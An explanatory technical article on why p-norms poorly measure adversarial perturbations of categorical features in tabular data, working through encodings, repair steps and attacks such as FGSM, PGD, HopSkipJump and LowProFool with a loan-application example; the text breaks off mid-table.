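# Measuring adversarial perturbations on categorical features, and why p-norms confine attacks to numeric inputs

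## Adversarial examples, feature types and p-norms

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Many of the best-known examples are photographs. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) changed a picture of a whale very slightly, and a neural network relabelled it a turtle. Researchers studying such attacks need to measure how far the altered input is from the original. The usual measures, p-norms, require subtracting one value from another. Subtraction makes sense for the brightness of a pixel or for an income, but not for an occupation or a type of device. Such categorical features are common in tables of records about people and payments.

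A bank might use a model to sort loan applicants into low and high risk, based on fields such as income, employment type and marital status. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, uses the same kind of application to show how such records mix numeric and categorical features. Suppose the model correctly rates an applicant who will probably default as high-risk. The applicant then edits one or two fields, and the model changes its rating to low risk. The applicant is no more likely to repay than before, so the new rating is an error and the edited application is an adversarial example.

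The edit has to be small. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) includes this in its definition, in which the attacker modifies the input "very slightly". *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) explains that, for images, an adversary without constraints may replace a given image with any other. Similarly, an applicant without constraints could submit a millionaire's application. The model would be correct to approve it, so the approval would reveal no weakness in the model.

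Researchers turn this into an optimisation problem in one of two ways. Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation (the change), f for the model and L for its loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. An attack can look for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

Or it can fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change it may make, and raise the loss as far as possible within that budget:

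maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the size of the change. The first case gives a distance. In the second, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker wanted. An untargeted attack, as written here, accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one.

A toy classifier from *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows how the two problems are related. It has three real-valued features and returns class 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃; otherwise it returns class 0. The input (1, 1, 1) falls in class 1. Suppose the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the three features, and the budget is 1. Adversarial examples then exist, since setting x₁ to 0 or 2 flips the class.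 A smaller change also works, since lowering x₁ to 0.4 reduces 4x₁ to 1.6, which is below x₂ + x₃ = 2. The limiting answer to the first problem is 0.5, and the second has a successful attack for any budget above 0.5 and none at or below it.

In both formulas, the altered input is x + δ, so every feature must allow addition. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, state the first problem more generally as minimising d(x′, x) over all misclassified inputs x′, where d is a distance function. This version doesn't require addition, but the available distance functions depend on the features.

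### Feature types

Feature types differ in the comparisons they support. A numeric feature holds real numbers or integers. A Boolean feature holds one of two values. An ordinal feature has values with an order but no fixed spacing. A categorical, or nominal, feature has values that are only names.

| Type | Example in a loan application | Same or different? | Which is greater? | By how much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
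| Real | Ratio of debt to income | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integer | Number of earlier loans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boolean | Owns a home | Yes | By convention (no = 0, yes = 1) | Yes, but always 0 or 1 |
| Ordinal | Education level | Yes | Yes | No |
| Categorical | Occupation | Yes | No | No |

Subtraction works for Boolean features, even though their values can be names, such as "yes" and "no". A Boolean has only one possible change, so the difference only needs to show whether two values match. If the values are coded as 0 and 1, the difference has size 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Subtraction doesn't work for features with three or more categories, because several changes are possible and it assigns them sizes whether or not those sizes mean anything.

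Ordinal features sit in between. A master's degree ranks above a bachelor's degree, which ranks above a school certificate, but nothing in the ranking fixes whether the two gaps are equal. (Usage varies. Izza and Marques-Silva call every ordered feature ordinal, including real-valued ones.)

### The norms

For p ≥ 1, the p-norm of a list of differences v = (v₁, …, vₙ) is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

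Suppose the applicant raises the stated income by 3 thousand dollars, lowers the requested loan by 4 thousand and leaves the years in the current job alone, so that v = (3, −4, 0). The common measures give four different answers:

- ℓ1, the Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute changes: |v₁| + … + |vₙ| = 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- ℓ2, the Euclidean distance, is the straight-line length: √(v₁² + … + vₙ²) = √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
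- ℓ∞, the Chebyshev distance, is the largest single change: max(|v₁|, …, |vₙ|) = 4.
- ℓ0, the Hamming distance, is the number of features whose values differ: 2.

A budget of 5 would allow this edit under ℓ2 and forbid it under ℓ1, so interpreting a value of ε requires knowing the norm. It also requires knowing the units. If the bank had recorded income in dollars, the first difference would be 3,000 and would account for nearly all of the distance. Researchers therefore rescale numeric features first; He and colleagues map each one to the range from 0 to 1.

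Papers often list ℓ0 with the p-norms, but it is not a norm, because doubling a vector must double its norm. Doubling the changes above to (6, −8, 0) raises the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms from 7, 5 and 4 to 14, 10 and 8, but the number of changed features stays at 2. ℓ0 has an advantage for categorical features because counting differences only requires checking whether two values are the same, which is possible for every feature type, whereas the true p-norms require subtraction.

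The measures also favour different kinds of attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe them for images. An ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to ε. The ℓ2 distance can stay small when many pixels each change a little. An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels change, but not by how much.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a physical argument for measuring perturbations with the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not change when every pixel changes by less than that. The argument also applies to other numeric features that an instrument records with limited precision, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a categorical feature such as occupation.

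Even for images, researchers treated p-norms only as approximations of perceptual similarity. Carlini and Wagner wrote that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and left the search for a better one to future work. They used ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ largely because earlier attacks and defences had used them, and noted that other domains need other distances. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020) later pointed out that a person may miss a few altered pixels, a small shift or a slight rotation, and found that no single metric captures all of these exactly. Jordan and colleagues add that a barely visible rotation can be far from the original image in any p-norm.

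There is a reasonable argument for using p-norms anyway, though it suits images better than tables. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a model that fails against norm-bounded attacks will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, although resisting norm-bounded attacks does not guarantee resistance to realistic ones. This seems right for images, where nearly every point close to a picture is another picture. The argument is much weaker for tables, because many of the points close to an encoded record are not valid records.

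### Encodings and the repair step

Most models take only numbers as input, so categories have to be converted first. Label encoding replaces each category with an arbitrary integer, such as 1 for carpenter, 2 for nurse and 3 for teacher, which gives the categories a made-up order. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others, so a carpenter becomes (1, 0, 0), a nurse (0, 1, 0) and a teacher (0, 0, 1). This avoids the made-up order but makes tables much wider. In Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, He and colleagues count 8 categorical features, which one-hot encoding turns into 99 columns alongside the 6 numeric ones.

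Replacing one category with another in a single one-hot encoded feature changes two columns, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. The ℓ0 distance is therefore 2 if it counts columns and 1 if it counts the original features.

Attacks designed for images treat every column as a number they can change slightly. Such an attack might change the nurse's one-hot entries to (0.3, 0.7, 0), which matches no category. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) list three ways a one-hot record can be invalid: an entry is neither 0 nor 1, several categories of one feature are active at once, or none is. Their tool, AURORA, offers versions of its attacks with a repair step that turns an invalid attacked record into a valid one. The step rounds numbers where a feature requires integers, and within each categorical feature it sets the highest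 entry to 1 and the rest to 0.

Repair alters the attack's perturbation. If nurse is encoded as (0, 1, 0), repairing (0.3, 0.7, 0) restores the original vector and removes the perturbation of that feature. Repairing (0.6, 0.4, 0) gives (1, 0, 0), which changes the occupation from nurse to carpenter.

Carlini and Wagner faced a mild form of this problem. Their attack treated pixel brightness as continuous, then rounded each pixel to one of 256 levels. Rounding sometimes undid the misclassification, but a search that changed one pixel at a time restored it in every case. Rounding moves a pixel by at most 1/510 of its range, or about 0.002. In contrast, rounding (0.6, 0.4, 0) to the one-hot vector (1, 0, 0) moves two entries by 0.4 each, so the resulting record can lie far from the point the attack found.

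### Families of attack

**Gradient attacks** address the second problem, raising the loss within a budget. The gradient of the loss records how fast the loss changes as each input coordinate changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The ℓ∞ size of the change is ε no matter how many coordinates there are, but the effect on the output can grow with their number. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output shifts by εmn. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes many small steps instead, clipping the result after each one so that no coordinate ends up more than ε from its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues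 describe it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from a random point in the allowed region and projects back into that region after each step. On two datasets of small images, they restarted it from as many as 100,000 random points per example and reached similar losses, which led them to treat PGD as representative of gradient attacks in general.

**Minimal-distance attacks** address the first problem by searching for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's output. For a linear model with decision boundary w·x + b = 0, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and a formula gives its length. DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current point, takes the shortest step to that approximation's boundary, and repeats until the label changes. In 2015 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported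 perturbations about five times smaller than those of FGSM, measured in ℓ2, which DeepFool minimises and FGSM does not. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises ‖δ‖ₚ + c·g(x + δ), which combines the size of the perturbation with a function g that is zero or negative exactly when the model returns the class the attacker wants. A search over the constant c finds the smallest value that still yields a misclassification. For ℓ0, which has no useful gradient, the attack alternates this optimisation with a step that freezes the pixels that matter least.

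**Decision-based attacks** need only the model's final label, not its gradients. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, however far away, and walks at random along the decision boundary towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the input misclassified. HopSkipJump makes better use of each query. It tries many small random moves around a boundary point, notes which of them the model misclassifies, and averages them into an estimate of the gradient's direction. Chen and colleagues built versions of it for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Both attacks still need a space in which an input can move part of the way towards the original.

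**Discrete search** works without such a space by repeatedly replacing one category with another and querying the model. *AdvCat* (2022), a tool for testing models with categorical inputs, stops when the attack succeeds, the number of modified features exceeds the budget or time runs out. The number of combinations makes the search difficult. Adult's 99 one-hot columns over 8 features allow 91 single switches and a few thousand ways to switch two features at once. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) classes the general problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It notes that even greedy search, which takes the best single switch each time, becomes very computationally expensive as features and categories multiply. Greedy search also tends to find weak adversarial examples, according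 to *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training* (2022). That paper's alternative gives each feature a probability distribution over its categories, adjusts the probabilities by gradient and then samples records from them.

*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) treats the search for adversarial examples as a shortest-path problem. Each valid record is a point on a graph, and each permitted change is an edge with a cost. If the attacker knows enough about the model, A\* search, a standard shortest-path algorithm, can find a misclassified record of provably minimal cost. The analyst can choose any costs, without using a norm.

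## A loan application under three encodings

A loan application shows where p-norms work and where they fail. The applicant in this example earns $48,000 a year, has 2 dependants, does not own a home and works as a nurse. The bank's form accepts incomes from $0 to $200,000, up to 5 dependants, and four occupations: carpenter, nurse, teacher and driver. Income and dependants are integers, home ownership is Boolean and occupation is categorical. The first three are easy to convert to numbers. For occupation, the bank could number the choices in the order they appear on the form, number them alphabetically, or use a one-hot encoding.

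### Integers and Booleans

Suppose the applicant raises the stated income to $58,000 and reports 1 dependant instead of 2. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, the changes are 0.05 and 0.2. The ℓ1 distance is then 0.25, the ℓ2 distance about 0.21 and the ℓ∞ distance 0.2. The bank's choice of range still matters, since a form that allowed 10 dependants would halve the second change. But the relative sizes of changes within one feature don't depend on the unit or the range. Going from 1 dependant to 2 is as large a change as going from 4 to 5, and a raise of $20,000 is twice as large as a raise of $10,000.

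Integer features have gaps between valid values. Adding one dependant changes the scaled value by 0.2, so a budget of 0.1 allows no valid change to that feature, and an attack that ignores the gap may produce 2.5 dependants. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured the effect of such gaps on images, whose pixels take whole values from 0 to 255. They ran 20 public tools that generate adversarial examples and converted the results back to valid images, which lowered the success rate of 14 tools. The success rate of the ℓ2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 100% to 10%, a far larger loss than Carlini and Wagner had reported.

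These failures come from how the attacks change the image, and attacks can avoid them while keeping the norm. BIM, which changes pixels by whole brightness levels, lost nothing. FGSM lost a little at a budget of 0.3, which is 76.5 levels, and nothing when Bu and colleagues set the budget to 76. They also defined the p-norms on integer images and built an attack that searches only those images. Its success rate was close to 100%.

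Boolean features suit p-norms because the choice of code has no effect. The bank may write "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, or the other way round, and every distance stays the same:

|(1 − a) − (1 − b)| = |a − b|

Flipping k Boolean features gives a distance of k in both ℓ1 and ℓ0, and √k in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance is 1 however many features flip.

Malware detectors often work entirely on Boolean features, which record whether an app has some property, such as a request for a particular permission. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, point out that any change to such data has an ℓ∞ distance of 1, and prefer ℓ0. The Android malware detector in *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) uses up to 1,461,078 Boolean features to describe each app. The attacker can change at most k of them, which the paper writes as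 an ℓ1 budget of k. On Boolean features, an ℓ0 budget of k would allow the same changes.

Gradient steps can work poorly even when the distance measure is sensible. Podschwadt and Takabi attacked a malware detector, a neural network with 500 Boolean features that missed 5.6% of malware without an attack. Repeated FGSM steps followed by rounding raised that share to 15.0% and changed 7.2 features on average. A method that added one whole feature at a time, choosing the one with the most helpful gradient, reached 32.8% with an average of 1.9 changes. Another method that flipped one feature at a time reached 12.7%, so whole flips do not always work better than gradient steps with rounding.

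Malware features and one-hot columns both hold only 0s and 1s, but malware features allow many more combinations. For example, an app can request access to both the camera and the microphone. An applicant's one-hot occupation code must contain exactly one 1, so flipping a single column never produces another occupation.

### Two numberings of the same occupations

Numbering the occupations in the order they appear on the form makes carpenter 1, nurse 2, teacher 3 and driver 4. Alphabetical order makes carpenter 1, driver 2, nurse 3 and teacher 4. The table gives the distance between each pair of occupations under both numberings, along with the ℓ1 distance under one-hot encoding.

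| Category switch | Order of the form | Alphabetical order | One-hot (ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and nurse | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Carpenter and teacher | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Carpenter and driver | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Nurse and teacher | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nurse and driver | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Teacher and driver | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under the first numbering, an attack with a budget of 1 can change "nurse" to "carpenter" or "teacher", but not to "driver". Under the second, it can change "nurse" to "driver" or "teacher", but not to "carpenter". Only the numbering differs, so a claim that the model resists every attack within a budget of 1 would depend on the order in which the jobs were listed.

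Rescaling the codes to the range from 0 to 1 also makes the distance between neighbouring codes depend on the number of occupations. With four occupations, the distance is 1/3. With 40, it would be 1/39 (about 0.026), so a budget too small to change the number of dependants would be enough to change the applicant's occupation.

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) used one-hot encoding in its experiments to avoid such distortions. The problem is easy to miss. In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues' survey of earlier attacks lists one paper that recommended label encoding without specifying a distance.

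### Why every switch must have the same length

A distance between occupations that doesn't depend on how they are numbered can make some switches longer than others only if it uses information from outside the list of categories.

Let d(a, b) be the distance from category a to category b, with d(a, a) = 0. The distance ignores the naming if

d(π(a), π(b)) = d(a, b)

for every permutation π of the categories, that is, for every way of exchanging their names. Now take any two switches, from a to b and from a′ to b′, where a differs from b and a′ differs from b′. Some permutation sends a to a′ and b to b′, and matches the remaining categories in any order. Applying the condition to that permutation gives

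d(a′, b′) = d(π(a), π(b)) = d(a, b)

so the two switches have the same length. For example, exchanging nurse with carpenter and teacher with driver turns the switch from nurse to teacher into the switch from carpenter to driver. The argument also covers a switch and its reverse, so the distance has to be symmetric.

The only remaining choice is the length shared by all pairs of categories. Setting it to 1 gives the Hamming distance on that feature. A Boolean feature has only one pair of categories, so requiring equal lengths loses nothing, which also shows why Booleans cause no trouble.

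*A note on distance variance for categorical variables* (Zhang, 2024) reports a related result in statistics. Distance variance measures how spread out a variable is. For a categorical variable, choosing a different distance only multiplies the distance variance by a constant, as one would expect if only the common length can vary.

Nurses may be more like teachers than like drivers, perhaps in their training or pay, and the proof is compatible with this. That similarity comes from facts about the jobs, which someone has to supply because the four names don't contain them. Three common sources of similarity are how often each category occurs, what outcomes go with it, and how much effort or money the attacker would need to switch categories.

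*Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) defines the distance between two categories as the difference between their average outcomes, rescaled so that the most different pair is at distance 1. Suppose 3% of teachers, 4% of nurses, 8% of carpenters and 13% of drivers have defaulted. Nurse is then 0.1 from teacher, 0.4 from carpenter and 0.9 from driver. Renaming the occupations doesn't change these distances, because each occupation keeps its default rate. The paper cautions that closeness in the data may differ from true closeness. For instance, two unrelated jobs with equal default rates would be at distance 0, so an attacker could switch between them without adding to the measured size of the perturbation.

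If the data don't distinguish between the categories, the distances become equal again. *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) compares several ways of deriving distances between categories from data. When all the categories of a feature are equally common, every method in the comparison gives each pair the same distance. (For methods that also use a second feature, the comparison assumes that each feature fully determines the other.)

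### Ordinal features

Suppose the form also asked for education, with four levels: school certificate, bachelor's degree, master's degree and doctorate. These levels have an order, which scrambling their names would destroy. A distance therefore doesn't have to stay the same when the names are scrambled, so the proof doesn't apply. The order rules out many codes, but the bank could still use either 1, 2, 3 and 4 or typical years of study, say 12, 16, 18 and 22.

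Under any increasing code, the step from a school certificate to a master's degree is longer than the step from a school certificate to a bachelor's degree, because it includes that step. Comparisons between separate steps depend on the code. The step from school certificate to bachelor's is as long as the step from bachelor's to master's under the first code, but twice as long under the second.

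Counting the levels an applicant crosses requires only their order, so it is a reasonable default. But the count depends on how finely the form divides the scale. If the bank added a two-year diploma between the school certificate and the bachelor's degree, the distance between those two would double, even though nobody's education had changed. One-hot encoding removes this dependence by discarding the order, so a jump from school certificate to doctorate covers the same distance as a jump to a bachelor's degree. A p-norm on an ordinal feature can therefore be informative, but small differences in its budget mean less than they would for income.

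### One-hot distances and budgets

One-hot encoding meets the condition in the proof. The code for nurse is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the code for teacher is (0, 0, 1, 0), so switching from nurse to teacher changes the vector by (0, −1, 1, 0). Every other switch also has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. The size of any switch is therefore 2^(1/p) for p ≥ 1, which gives 2 in ℓ1, √2 (about 1.41) in ℓ2 and, in the limit, 1 in ℓ∞. Each switch changes two columns, so its ℓ0 count is 2.

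Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write that p-norm distances support only numeric features. Their example is a fraud detector that takes a transaction's amount and the device that sent it, and they ask whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible. One-hot encoding does let a p-norm assign a size to that change, but the size would be the same for a change from an Android phone to a bank's own terminal, so it doesn't help answer their question.

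The encoding also determines how large a change in category is relative to changes in other features, usually without anyone choosing that ratio. Scaled income can change by at most 1, so changing occupation produces twice the ℓ1 distance of moving income from $0 to $200,000. Changing the home ownership answer produces a distance of 1 if it is stored as a single Boolean column, but 2 in ℓ1 and √2 in ℓ2 if the bank's software one-hot encodes it as separate "yes" and "no" columns.

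*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) notes that an ℓ2 attack must therefore either "severely restrict categorical modifications" or allow very large perturbations. In the nurse's application, the smallest ℓ2 budget that allows a change of occupation is √2, or about 1.414. With the same budget, the applicant could instead remain a nurse, raise the stated income to $200,000, claim 5 dependants and become a homeowner. Those changes measure 0.76, 0.6 and 1, which gives a total ℓ2 distance of about 1.392.

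ℓ∞ is worse, because no budget separates small categorical changes from large ones. If the attacked record must be valid, a budget below 1 forbids every category switch. A budget of 1 allows every change to every feature at once, so the applicant could submit any application that the form accepts.

This can make a model look robust when it isn't. Izza and Marques-Silva call a classifier ε-robust at an input if no misclassified input lies within ε of it, and they allow an extra constraint on which inputs count. If only valid records count and the attacker can change only the occupation, every classifier is ε-robust in ℓ∞ for every ε below 1, including one that approves all teachers and rejects all nurses.

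A repair step changes the thresholds. Suppose an attack has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.51 and moves the nurse's code to (0, 0.49, 0.51, 0). The entry for teacher is now the largest, so the repair step produces (0, 0, 1, 0). The occupation has switched, and the repaired record is at an ℓ∞ distance of 1, almost twice the budget. The same happens in the other norms:

| Norm | Smallest perturbation that repair turns into a switch | Distance after repair |
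|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Just above 1 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | Just above 0.71 | 1.41 |
| ℓ∞ | Just above 0.5 | 1 |

When researchers report the budget but count successes after repair, some of their successful examples exceed that budget. An attack that rechecked the distance after repair would have to discard those examples, which would bring back the original thresholds.

FGSM has a further problem when the budget exceeds 0.5. If the gradients for carpenter and teacher are both positive, a budget of 0.51 raises both entries from 0 to 0.51, and they tie for the largest. If the repair step breaks the tie by taking the first, the new occupation depends on the order of the columns, which is the kind of dependence one-hot encoding was supposed to remove.

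Experiments by He and colleagues in 2024 are consistent with the threshold of 0.5. They attacked three models trained on the Adult census dataset, giving FGSM and PGD an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Neither attack changed sex, race or marital status in any of the 6,513 adversarial examples for each combination of attack and model. With that budget, the largest entry in a one-hot code can fall only to 0.7 and the others can rise only to 0.3, so repair always restores the original category. The researchers warned against concluding that FGSM and PGD protect features that should stay fixed, since neither method has a mechanism for doing so. DeepFool, which has no fixed budget, changed marital status in 1,096 of the 6,513 examples against the neural network.

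Some researchers explicitly restrict attacks to numeric features. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) freezes every one-hot column and perturbs six continuous features, which keeps the attacked features the same across the training methods it compares. The p-norm then has a clear meaning, but the results don't cover an applicant who lies about their occupation.

### Differentiating, adding, projecting and interpolating

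Image attacks also perform arithmetic on their inputs, so a better distance measure alone would not make them work on categorical features.

**Differentiating.** A derivative describes the effect of a very small change. Under label encoding, the derivative at nurse compares code 2 with values such as 2.01, which belong to no occupation. Its sign points either towards carpenter or towards teacher and driver, and this grouping comes from the numbering. One-hot encoding is more helpful, because each occupation has its own derivative. If g is the gradient of the loss, then

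g(teacher) − g(nurse)

estimates how much the loss would rise if the nurse became a teacher. The estimate is exact when the loss is linear in these columns. Otherwise it extrapolates from a tiny step to one of length √2, across points that correspond to no valid record. It can still be a useful way to rank switches before trying them. Models built from decision trees, which are common for tabular data, offer no useful gradient at all. Silva and colleagues had to leave the Carlini-Wagner attack out of their tests on such a model for this reason.

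Raising income by $10,000 makes sense for nearly every applicant, but switching from nurse to teacher makes sense only for nurses. In one-hot form, that switch is the vector (0, −1, 1, 0). Adding it to a carpenter's code gives (1, −1, 1, 0), which does not represent any occupation. A categorical change therefore depends on the starting category, whereas a numeric perturbation can often be reused on other records. Attacks that add up many small steps have the same problem. Three steps of 0.1 towards teacher and three towards driver leave a nurse's record split among nurse, teacher and driver, although the applicant can have only one of these jobs.

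After each step, PGD projects the input back to the nearest point within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget on numeric features, this only requires clipping each feature separately. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) contrasts images, where clipping is enough, with tables that mix continuous, integer and categorical features. For tables, it uses the CaFA attack, which checks each perturbed record against the table's rules with a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. If the record breaks a rule, CaFA lets some features change further until the record is valid.

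Any two one-hot codes are √2 apart in ℓ2 distance. With a budget smaller than √2, the only valid code within reach of the nurse's code is the nurse's own, so projecting onto the valid codes within the budget always undoes the change. A larger budget allows other occupations, but a perturbed point may not have a unique nearest code. For example, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) is equally close to nurse and teacher.

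*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) makes projection work by letting a one-hot code be any list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The nurse's occupation can then temporarily be encoded as 70% nurse and 30% teacher. These mixtures form a connected region, called a simplex, with the real occupations at its corners. The perturbed record must stay within this region and within a weighted ℓ1 budget, whose weights reflect the attacker's costs. To satisfy both, the attack uses Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto each region in turn and corrects for earlier projections.

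The method makes training practical. A graph search over real categories took 1 to 10 seconds to find one adversarial example, which is too slow to repeat throughout training on about 100,000 records. But the mixtures are not applications anyone could submit, and Kireev and colleagues returned to graph search when they evaluated the trained models. An earlier relaxation that required entries to be non-negative, but not to sum to 1, performed much worse.

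Decision-based attacks such as HopSkipJump look for the decision boundary by interpolating between the original input and a misclassified one. The midpoint between incomes of $48,000 and $120,000 is $84,000, which is a valid income. If the bank numbers occupations in the order they appear on the form, the midpoint between carpenter and teacher is nurse. If it numbers them alphabetically, the midpoint is 2.5, which doesn't correspond to any occupation. Nurse is arguably the more misleading result because it looks valid.

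With one-hot encoding and a repair step, interpolating between the original record and the misclassified one switches all the differing categories at once. Let t run from 0 at the original record to 1 at the misclassified one. A feature that changes from nurse to teacher has an entry of 1 − t for nurse and t for teacher, so repair switches it at t = 0.5. Every other one-hot feature that differs between the two records also switches at t = 0.5, so a search along the line can never find a record in which only one of them has changed, even if that change alone would have caused the misclassification.

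HopSkipJump also makes random moves away from the line, and the original attack does not keep them close to valid records. Silva and colleagues ran its untargeted version on 1,000 records of network traffic. Without repair, one-hot columns that should hold only 0 or 1 reached values as high as 247,739, and the model's prediction changed for 81.8% of the records. Repair at the end lowered that figure to 42.9%, so much of the model's apparent weakness came from records that could not exist.

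### The Hamming distance and gradient attacks

As a measure, ℓ0 works for every feature type. It counts changed features, so every category switch has a length of 1, as the proof requires. Its main weakness as a measure is that it doesn't reflect the size of a numeric change, so a budget of 1 lets the nurse raise the stated income from $48,000 to $200,000 as easily as to $48,001.

The number of changed features is harder to use inside a gradient attack. It changes only when a feature leaves or returns to its original value, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction. The set of points within the budget is also not convex, meaning that the straight line between two of its points can leave the set. With a budget of 1, the applicant may change either occupation or income, but the midpoint between those two altered records differs from the original in both features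 and so exceeds the budget. The set of points within a p-norm budget is closed and convex for every p ≥ 1. It therefore always has a unique nearest point in Euclidean distance, which makes projection well defined.

With numeric features, a simple way round this is to keep the k largest changes and undo the rest. In a mixed table, someone first has to decide which changes are largest. Suppose an attack has moved the occupation 30% of the way from nurse to teacher and raised the income by $50,000, which is 0.25 on the scaled range. The partial switch measures about 0.42 in ℓ2, so with k = 1 the rule would keep it and undo the income change. The repair step would then turn the occupation back to nurse, leaving no change at all, even though the income change might have fooled the model.

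Attack designers can also replace the count with something smoother. He et al. (2025) tried three options: a smooth approximation of the count, a greedy selection of features after the attack, and an ℓ1 penalty. The ℓ1 penalty is convex and easy to optimise, but on one-hot columns it is 0.6 for moving 30% of the way from nurse to teacher and 2 for the full switch, while the count is the same for both. An attack can therefore reduce its ℓ1 penalty by stopping at a mixture that the bank's form would not accept.

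Attacking a single feature is simpler without gradients. Only three other occupations could replace "nurse", so an attacker who can query the model can try them all.

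## Weighted norms in credit scoring and fraud detection

Under an ordinary p-norm, a change of 0.1 counts the same in every scaled feature. But a loan officer would probably look harder at some features than at others, so a false income is more likely to attract attention than a false number of pets. Two groups of researchers built this idea into attacks on credit and fraud models by giving each feature a weight. The weights adjust how much each feature counts, but they don't provide a meaningful distance between two values of a categorical feature, such as two occupations.

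### LowProFool

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, introduced an attack called LowProFool, short for "low profile". It measures a perturbation δ by its weighted norm

‖v ⊙ δ‖ₚ

where v lists one positive weight per feature and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A high weight marks a feature that an expert is likely to check. Ballet and colleagues had no record of what experts check, so they used the Pearson correlation between each feature and the outcome. This number runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two numeric variables follow a straight line. They dropped the sign and scaled the list of weights to length 1.

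The attack looks for a perturbation that makes this function small:

g(δ) = L(x + δ, t) + λ‖v ⊙ δ‖ₚ

Here t is the class the attacker wants, so a low loss L means that the model is close to returning it. The constant λ sets how heavily the attack penalises noticeable changes. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of g and move δ a small step in the direction that lowers g.
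3. Add δ to the original record and clip each feature to the range found in the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Of all the misclassified records found along the way, return the one with the smallest weighted distance.

In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues call LowProFool an updated version of DeepFool, but its two-part objective is closer to that of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

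Suppose income has a correlation of 0.24 with repayment and the number of dependants has a correlation of −0.07. Scaling gives weights of 0.96 and 0.28. The nurse from the earlier example could get the loan either by raising the stated income from $48,000 to $68,000 or by reporting 1 dependant instead of 2.

| Edit | Scaled change | Weight | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by $20,000 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.096 |
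| One dependant fewer | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.056 |

An attack that minimises the ordinary distance would change the income, while LowProFool would change the dependants. The weighting has the same effect as multiplying each column by its weight and then using an ordinary p-norm. It affects how a change in one feature compares with a change in another, but not how two changes to the same feature compare.

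Ballet and colleagues tested the attack on four credit datasets: German Credit, Australian Credit, Default Credit Card and Lending Club. They trained a neural network on each and attacked 250 records using the ℓ2 norm. The distances below are averages over successful attacks.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | ℓ2 distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | LowProFool | 94.0% | 0.344 | 0.039 |
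| | DeepFool | 100% | 0.210 | 0.076 |
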